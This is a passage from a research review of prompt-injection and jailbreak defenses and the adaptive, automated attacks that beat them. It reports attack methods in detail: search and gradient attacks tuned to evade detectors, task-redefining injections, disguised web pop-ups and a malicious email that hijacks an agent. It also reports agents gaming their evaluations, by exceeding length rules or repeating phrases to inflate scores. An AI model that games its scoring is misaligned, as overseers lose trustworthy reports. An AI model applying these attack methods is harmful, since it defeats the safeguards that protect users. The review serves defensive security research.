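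The last two defenses use a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel shows a model the suspicious text and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails, the text probably contained instructions that interfered with the task. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction presumably came from the material and not the user.

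### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks try variants and build on the best ones, but they come up with new variants in different ways.

In the gradient-based version, a program calculated which words to swap, much as an attacker calculates changes to an image. This method is less reliable for text because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model wrote the attacks, and a training program adjusted that model to favor attacks that scored well. This version had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, and another language model graded the results from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

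More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch what the agent did after each attempt, but nobody told them that a defense might be running.

Automatic scores can be misleading. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defense. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such results.

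### How often the attacks succeeded

The researchers tested the two jailbreak defenses, Circuit Breakers and RPO, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of the requests against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. It also succeeded every time against StruQ, where the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model do a different task from the one the user requested, such as detecting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. The attack always got past the detector, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

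The researchers tested the other eight defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work and an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. They used 80 scenarios and counted an attack as successful if the search found at least one injection that worked. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised that rate to 96%. The table shows the remaining seven defenses with two underlying models.

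| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
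| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses, while the search succeeded over 95% of the time. Rates as low as 1% occurred only with some underlying models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, these defenses hardly stopped even the fixed attack. PIGuard and MELON better illustrate how testing with a fixed attack can create a false sense of security, because they stopped that attack in every scenario.

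The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Did the defenses fail because they relied on known attacks?

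The guards rely most on known attacks. Three of the four are classifiers trained on harmless text and collected attacks, and Google has not published the details of the fourth, Model Armor. RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign also learned from attacks, according to Nasr and colleagues, but they change how the model responds instead of trying to recognize an attack. Data Sentinel's detector learned from simulated attackers, but it judges a text by how it affects another task. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON use no examples of attacks.

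Attackers beat all of these defenses, so reliance on signatures cannot be the whole explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard, a trained classifier, even resisted attacks better than the defenses that used no examples. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

MELON shows that a defense can fail even if it doesn't use signatures. It looks for something close to an invariant, since an injection has to make the agent do something. But the injection only has to work during the real run, and MELON relies on it working during the summary as well. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios by finding injections that worked only in the real run, without any information about MELON. When the researchers gave it a description of the defense, it succeeded in 95%.

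The attack on Data Sentinel succeeded by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. *PIArena*, a platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, also showed that defenses face fundamental difficulties when the attacker's task aligns with the user's. In such cases, even a person may not be able to tell which instructions are illegitimate.

As far as their designs are public, these defenses all leave the decision to a model that reads the attacker's text. An attacker who can try different texts can look for one that leads the model to the wrong decision, whether or not the model learned from past attacks. Signature-based defenses may also fail on a new attack even if the attacker has never heard of the defense.

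Attackers can also learn about a defense by reading its code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how AI coding assistants such as Claude Code found the hidden prompts and assumptions in the defenses Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants then wrote new attacks, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Adaptation or just more attempts?

AgentDojo's fixed attack uses one standard text, while the search can try hundreds. Some of the difference in their results could therefore come from the number of attempts rather than from anything the attacker learned.

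Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested these two explanations separately in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model reviews code and the attacker tries to get a vulnerable program approved. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

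Over 945 contests, the attackers succeeded in the first round 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. By round 15, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. The increase alone does not show that the attackers learned anything, because an attack with a constant 1% chance of success would also work at least once in 15 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%.

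The researchers therefore ran another 72 contests in three of the scenarios, again with up to 15 attempts each. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not won none of the other 36. The sample is small, and the true success rate without this information could be almost 10%, but learning from earlier attempts clearly helped.

Successful attacks also tended to be specific to their target. The researchers replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the others. A benchmark of attacks developed against one model may therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable another model is.

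These experiments did not include published defenses, but the researchers tried a simple one of their own, a paragraph telling the defending model to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Across six scenarios, this reduced the attackers' success rate from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, but did nothing to prevent the defender from leaking a password in another. In a separate test, letting the defender remember earlier rounds reduced the success rate from 57% to 31%.

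### Attacks that include the detector

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) beat eight defenses by designing an attack for each one. They had white-box access to two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and used 100 test cases. Their program added a string of text to each injection and adjusted that string to make the agent carry out the attacker's instruction.

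When a detector was in the way, the program minimized

L = αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect.

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to obey, and L_detect is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each goal. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the program alternated between the goals. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against image detectors in 2017.

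Protect AI's detector, which Nasr and colleagues later tested, caught 61% of the original injections. It caught 1% of the adapted injections aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Every adaptive attack in the study succeeded more than half the time, even against the Llama agent, which had followed only 9% of the original injections when it had no defense.

The researchers also tried strings that the program had optimized without accounting for the defense. One of the defenses paraphrases incoming text to break up such strings. On the Llama agent, these ordinary strings succeeded against it in 8% of cases, while strings adapted to the paraphrasing succeeded in 54%.

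### When a new fixed attack is enough

Some defenses fail before anyone adapts an attack to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for agents that browse websites. Earlier benchmarks used pop-ups that openly stated the malicious instruction. This benchmark uses ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, and hides the malicious destination in the page's code.

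The researchers made 180 fixed pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the buttons and fields on the page. In the adaptive attack, a language model revised each page for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defense. This attack succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, against both kinds of agent.

However, the fixed pages had already succeeded in about 80% of runs, averaged over the same defenses. Both versions of the WARD detector had stopped all the old pop-ups in a test with the agent that gets the list. The new fixed pages succeeded in 87% to 89% of runs against both versions, close to the 89% without any defense. The old and new attacks are both meant to make the agent click on something harmful, but WARD seems to have learned what the old ones looked like.

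Adaptation mattered more for defenses that had worked against the fixed pages. SnapGuard checks how complex a screenshot looks and searches it for suspicious phrases. Adapting the pages to SnapGuard raised the attack's success rate from 16% to 81% against the agent that gets the list. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from the complexity check, and plain borders around the screenshots had triggered many of them. An attacker can change such features without weakening the attack. ICD, which shows the agent examples of careful reasoning, did better with the agent that sees only screenshots, but adaptation still raised the attack's success rate from 37% to 70%.

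Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their fixed attack pages. The retrained version stopped all of them, but its false positive rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

### Did PromptArmor survive an adaptive attack?

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported a much better result in *PromptArmor*. Their defense uses a general-purpose language model, with no stored attacks or special training, to find and remove injections in the material an agent retrieves. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 55% to 0% and wrongly flagged only 0.56% of harmless material.

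The researchers ran an adaptive test of PromptArmor using AgentVigil, a program that writes attack templates and improves them based on how well they work. They ran it against agents protected by PromptArmor and kept the five best templates, which succeeded against the protected agents in 0.34% of cases.

The low number could mean that PromptArmor is strong or that the templates were weak. Without PromptArmor, the same five templates succeeded in 37% of cases, while templates that AgentVigil had developed against unprotected agents succeeded in 70%. A program that improves its attacks by building on successful ones has little to build on if nearly all its attacks fail. The test also used the same five templates for every task, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search generated new injections for each scenario and received detailed feedback on failed attempts.

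Nasr and colleagues cite PromptArmor as a defense whose designers, Shi and colleagues, tested it with a general attack program, AgentVigil, without adapting the program to the defense. The test was still somewhat adaptive, because AgentVigil got feedback from the protected agents. Shi and colleagues left out white-box attacks because most agents run on models whose internals outsiders cannot see. That exclusion is reasonable for many real attackers, but Nasr and colleagues' search did not need white-box access either.

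PromptArmor might be harder to beat than the guards in the table. It uses a much more capable model, which also sees the user's request and can notice when an instruction is unrelated to that request. Zhan and colleagues' attack evaded detectors of this type, but only with small models and white-box access. No one has yet run a search like Nasr and colleagues' against PromptArmor, so its 0.34% result is better evidence of how it handles AgentVigil's templates than of how it would handle a determined attacker.

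### Are these tests too hard on the defenses?

Few real attackers would use as much computing power on one target as Nasr and colleagues did, so defending against weaker attackers can still be worthwhile. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on computer hardware research, compares this to building houses that keep out petty thieves but would not survive a nuclear attack. It also notes that simple attacks remain common after advanced ones appear, because advanced attacks take a lot of engineering.

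Nasr and colleagues' search usually needed far fewer than 800 queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median ranged from 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. An attacker with access to the same product could make that many attempts in private and send the victim only the version that works. Nasr and colleagues were not trying to measure how much effort an attack takes, however, and they accept that guards can stop unsophisticated attackers.

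Tests with a small attack budget still reveal differences between defenses. In *CounterSteer* (2026), an attacker had six rounds to improve its injections against the open model gpt-oss-20b. The attacks succeeded 67% of the time without a defense, 53% with PromptGuard 2 and 17% with PIGuard. The difference between the two guards would matter a good deal to a company worried about casual attackers, even if a more patient attacker could beat both.

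The contest results also show that a defense can slow attackers down without stopping them. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of the submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an average participant would need about 9 attempts to succeed once without MELON and 250 with it. But with one version of GPT-5, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it.

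"Adaptive" can also mean different things. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker could read the conversation between the user and the agent and tailor the injection to it. PIGuard reduced this attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 6%, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 55%. The attacker adapted to the conversation but apparently didn't try to get around PIGuard, which probably explains much of the difference from the 71% in Nasr and colleagues' test.

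### Combined defenses and hidden scores

These studies mostly tested defenses one at a time, but a company could use several together. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a combination could be stronger. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also worked against combined guards. Their detailed results include pairs of defenses too, because they tested guards on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained as a defense. With PIGuard added, the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios on MetaSecAlign and 61% on the ordinary Llama model. With MELON, it succeeded in 84% and 95%, respectively. Using MetaSecAlign instead of ordinary Llama therefore helped a little with MELON and not at all with PIGuard, though these results do not rule out better combinations.

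The people in the contest beat every guard without receiving its confidence score, so Nasr and colleagues' finding that the guards can be beaten doesn't depend on the score. The search did receive it, which made it easier to tell which failed attempts came close. A company can easily hide the score, and the 71% to 94% success rates against the guards might be lower without it.

### Newer models

Zhan and colleagues used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the web-agent benchmark optimized its attacks on a model of similar size. Nasr and colleagues used larger models, but most developers have since replaced them.

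The success rate varied considerably by model. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, less often than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defense except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would bring the success rate against GPT-5 Mini close to the others, but they did not test this.

More recent results suggest that newer models resist attacks better but are still not secure. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defense setups against more than 20,000 attacks by an attacker that could keep learning for hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect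 itself eventually failed.

Because an attack's success depends so much on the number of attempts, a single success rate is a poor measure of a defense. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore reports success as a function of the attacker's budget. Some designers now also test their own defenses more thoroughly. The tests in *AttriGuard* (2026) gave the attacker a description of the defense, information about which actions it had blocked, and 200 attempts per case. When the budget is published, a company can compare it with the budget its own attackers could have, and the next research team can test with a larger one.

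## What can automated attackers do against current models?

Testing a defense with hundreds of attempts per target is practical only because programs now do much of a human red-teamer's work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites Perez et al. (2022) as an early example. They used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to find the harmful answers.

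Later attackers use feedback from each attempt. PAIR, whose prompts RTV often missed, reads the target's refusal before it rewrites the request. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several versions at once and scores the target's replies to decide which versions to keep. Both start from scratch with each new request, whereas attackers trained by reinforcement learning can apply what they have learned to new cases.

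### Static and adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks used 7,826 requests covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and misinformation. For the persuasion and search attacks, an open language model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote the prompts. It saw only the target's text replies.

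A program flagged answers that looked harmful, and five models from different companies then judged them. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of the five agreed.

| Attack | Feedback from the target | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | None | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | None | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Each reply | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
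| Tree search (TAP) | Replies and their scores | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The fixed disguises included encodings, ciphers and standard role-play texts. Franco tried six on each request, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. They succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 (at most 1.0% of requests) and 17 times against Fable 5 (at most 0.2%). Anthropic seems to have dealt with these well-known disguises effectively.

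The rates in the table are not directly comparable, because one search attempt can include many queries. A single PAIR attempt could include up to 96 messages, with up to 12 in each of eight parallel conversations. Tree search had up to three levels, with several messages at each. PAIR's figures also cover only some kinds of request, because Franco did not finish the PAIR tests.

Franco concludes that most of the remaining weakness is to adaptive attacks, but some attacks also succeed without adapting. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once, using the kinds of argument that might persuade a person, and gets no feedback. This worked almost as often as tree search on Fable 5.1. Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of tree search's successes came at the first level, presumably before the attacker had seen any reply.

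Persuasion and tree search use a language model to write new text for each request, while a fixed disguise applies the same transformation every time. A defender can learn to recognize that transformation, which may partly explain the difference between the disguises and the other attacks.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could explain some of the increase in successful persuasion, from 0.4% to 7.6%. It is unlikely to be the only cause, since tree search's success rate on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco considers the direction of the overall change more reliable than its size.

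Much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from returning empty replies. Across the persuasion and tree-search tests, it did this on 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Leaving out the empty replies made little difference to the persuasion results. An empty reply still stops an attack, but the test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how often harmless requests would get empty replies too.

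The models also had different weaknesses. Persuasion and tree search together got Opus 4.8 to help exploit software vulnerabilities in 22% of attempts, but never got either Fable model to do so. For requests about psychological manipulation, they succeeded in 46% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any model and type of request.

All these rates depend on how many of the five judges must agree. If Franco had required all five to agree, the combined success rate of persuasion and tree search would have fallen from 5.8% to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, from 2.7% to 0.8% for Fable 5 and from 8.2% to 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 would still have been the most robust and Fable 5.1 the least.

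### A hundred million combinations of known attacks

Combining known techniques gives an attacker many more static attacks. In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI measured how well this works. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from research papers, public code and online forums.

Each attack combines a basic strategy with any number of 21 optional additions, at most one change of format and an optional follow-up message. The additions alone allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, selections, and there are more than 10⁸ valid combinations in total.

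The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. Their 360 requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five domains. To save money, they tried every combination on a few requests first and tested only the promising ones on all 72 in a domain.

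| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise helped a great deal against the two weaker models. The share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer chose techniques that had tended to work in the past and did not tailor the attacks to any of the models.

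The automated scoring probably missed some successes. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failed attempts as successes. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether their instructions were correct.

### What does it cost to find a universal jailbreak?

If testing one candidate costs c dollars and a share p of candidates work, an attacker who picks at random will spend on average

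C = c / p.

For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random candidates worked, so p is 0.063. The $58 estimate therefore implies that testing each candidate cost about $3.65. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, p is 0.018 and the cost per candidate was about $5.

This formula gives no answer when none of the candidates work, since p might be zero. But the researchers could still calculate how large p might plausibly be. The chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, they could therefore be 95% confident that p was no more than about 0.3%. An attacker would then have to test at least 333 candidates on average, and the expected cost would be at least

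C ≥ cn / 3.

Timm and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to get their lower bound of about $14,200. They assume the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops those that fail more than half the time, and tests the rest on about 100. They also adjust for successful candidates that are only slight variations of each other.

By the same detailed method, a universal jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The exception is biology, where no random candidate was universal for either model, so the $14,200 bound applies to them too.

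The exact prices are uncertain. For cyberattacks, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5, while the detailed estimate is $206. But the models' ranking stayed the same under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

The lower bound also partly reflects how long the researchers searched. If they had tested 2,000 candidates and found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no harder to attack. The bound applies only to attackers who choose at random from this set of techniques, so an attacker with a better method might succeed well below it.

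### Would a defender have to list every combination?

A defender who added 10,000 of the 10⁸ combinations to a list every day would need about 27 years to finish. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the combinations in the test without such a list, which Timm and colleagues credit to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The number of combinations is a poor measure of how hard they are to stop, as with the arrangements of the Ghost virus, because they all come from the same 67 techniques and ask for the same kinds of harmful information.

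Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They left out attackers that search against the live target because running such a search for every model and request would have cost too much. They note that these attackers can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's announcement describes the leaderboard as a minimum estimate of how vulnerable the models are.

A model can also resist universal jailbreaks and still give some harmful answers. An attacker who needs the answer to one question doesn't need a method that works for most questions. In an earlier round of tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 either, but Franco's tree search succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests to that model, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5.

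Automated search has also produced universal jailbreaks for well-defended systems. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack had succeeded against guards from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

### Attack programs written by AI agents

The AI agents in *Claudini* started with the code and results of the attack programs they later outperformed. They repeatedly wrote a new version, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

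One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best program got 80% of 40 dangerous requests past it, while the best existing program got 47.5% past it. A separate run, in which the agent could not see the first run's findings, gave a similar improvement.

Another target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. The best agent-written program made it print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best existing program, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The agents developed their program on three unrelated models and never tested it on MetaSecAlign, so it was a better general attack rather than one designed around a particular defense.

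All these programs need white-box access, so they cannot directly attack closed models such as Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the improvement came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. The agents did much worse when they started with only one existing program, even though they could search the internet.

The agents also needed some supervision. When one ran out of real improvements, it began to cheat on its evaluation, for instance by using longer attack texts than the rules allowed. This lowered its reported error but did not improve its attacks on new requests. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with the attacker that raised its score by repeating a phrase.

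*Claudini* recommends attacks of this kind as a minimum test for any new defense. This seems sensible, since designers could run them without inventing an attack themselves. But even if a defense passes, someone who has studied it might still find a better attack.

### Developers attack their own models

Companies can use automated attackers to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to test the agent in its web browser. The attacker can try an injection in a simulation before submitting it, and then read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker gets more feedback than an outsider's would.

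In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained an updated version of the agent against newly discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

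GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It trains against several defending models that learn at the same time. GPT-Red is rewarded when a permitted attack succeeds, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent main models.

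In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against several defenders made its attacks more varied and more specific to each target. Attacks that worked on one model did not always work on another, as Jain, Hartmann and Li had also found.

Wallace and colleagues tested how much feedback helps by giving two attackers the same number of queries. One could see the results of its earlier queries, while the other made independent attempts. The attacker with feedback succeeded more often, especially when both had many queries. This supports the result of a much smaller experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li.

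People outperformed automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in far more of another competition's scenarios than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

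### Did this training make GPT-5.6 secure?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the new model resisted prompt injections much better than earlier ones. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded, and none of the human contestants' recorded attacks did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2026), the comparison is with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model from four months earlier.

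The result of under 4% is hard to interpret because GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the test. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist prompt injection in general, or only GPT-Red's methods. OpenAI checked this by excluding the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and some kinds of task from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks, but many new ones still worked.

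OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The company plans to continue automated red-teaming for as long as the model is in use.

An attacker that the developer did not build is a stronger test of this training. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) attacked two other models in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on a benchmark of 560 cases in which an injection tries to make an AI agent do something its user did not request. The attacker was a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and its only feedback during training was whether each attack had worked.

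Two earlier methods for training attackers had a success rate of 0% against both models. The attackers had no successes to learn from, much as AgentVigil may have had too few against PromptArmor, so the result does not show that the models were secure.

Yin and colleagues changed the training so that the attacker had some successes to learn from at each stage. The new attacker succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The training tasks came from one of the three test domains, but the attacker also did well in the other two, succeeding in 97% and 88% of cases against Luna and 45% and 32% against Terra.

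Single attempts against Terra worked 18.3% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would work in 87% of cases (1 − 0.817¹⁰). At least one worked in only 45% of cases, so Terra must have been much easier to attack in some cases than in others.

These results suggest that training against one strong attacker leaves weaknesses that another can find. They do not directly contradict OpenAI's results, because Yin and colleagues used different test cases and did not report attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker trained on Terra also succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6 Luna, even though it had received no feedback from that model.

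## Can defenders keep up by patching quickly?

Since late 2022, researchers have kept finding ways around chatbots' safety controls. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes the pattern as "Close one loophole, and another would open." A developer could accept this and focus on detecting each new jailbreak early and blocking everything like it.

Antivirus companies have relied on quick updates for decades, although the Storm worm's distributors could replace variants faster than the companies released signatures. A chatbot developer has an advantage over these companies because the developer's guard runs on its own servers. An update protects every user at once, and attackers have to send their attempts to those servers, where the developer can look for them.

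*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach for language models. Attackers had broken even strong defenses within hours of their release, and a decade of work on image classifiers had brought little progress. The researchers therefore asked how much a defender could learn from a few successful attacks.

### Learning from a single example

Peng and colleagues used six published jailbreak strategies, such as writing the harmful request in a cipher or leading the conversation toward a forbidden topic over several messages. The defender saw one or more successful attacks from each strategy. A language model then summarized the strategy behind an example and imitated it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.

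The researchers compared five ways of using these imitations:

- A language model wrote regular expressions that matched the attacks.
- They retrained the guard, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- They trained a simple classifier on the prompts' embeddings.
- They left the guard unchanged but showed it the five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt.
- A language model wrote text to add to users' prompts that would neutralize the known attacks.

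Retraining the guard worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new requests that used the same strategies, averaged over three chatbot models. The regular expressions reduced it more than 15-fold.

The next test used variants that the defender had not seen. For the cipher strategy, for example, the defender had seen a letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, while the test used Morse code. The retrained guard still reduced the success rate by 93.6%. The regular expressions did much worse on the variants than on the original strategies, presumably because they matched how the original attacks were written.

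Generating more imitations made a large difference, while using a more capable model to write them generally helped less. This helps defenders, because generating a thousand more imitations costs little.

Retraining also barely increased the number of harmless prompts the guard blocked. By contrast, the web-agent detector WARD flagged many harmless pop-ups after Zhang and colleagues retrained it. The tests may partly explain the difference. Peng and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations from which others had already removed inappropriate content, and few of those would resemble a jailbreak. The harmless pop-ups in the WARD test were versions of the attacks.

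The researchers also chose all the variants, including Morse code, before they patched the guard, and nobody then searched for a version that the patched guard would miss. The 15-fold reduction therefore measures how well the patch covers similar attacks, and an adaptive adversary would probably get past the guard more often.

Even without adapting, an attacker could still succeed by repeating a patched strategy. If the patch reduces a strategy's success rate from 30% to 2%, 50 independent attempts still have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. The developer would have to notice the failed attempts and stop the attacker before one succeeds.

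Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after the model has given it, for example by having a slower program review the conversation. Otherwise, the developer would have no example to learn from. Even then, at least one attacker gets an answer before the patch exists.

### How quickly do detectors go out of date?

Jailbreaks change over time even when nobody is trying to evade a particular detector. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. The researchers used these votes to simulate how jailbreaks became popular and fell out of use.

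In one study, researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. Each week, the detector labeled the latest prompts itself, and the researchers added them to its training data as if every label were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Having people label every prompt worked no better.

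Self-labeling, in which a detector trains on its own labels, works if jailbreaks change slowly. Last week's detector can then recognize a new jailbreak by its resemblance to old ones, and next week's detector learns its new features. Self-labeling fails on an entirely new kind of jailbreak, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

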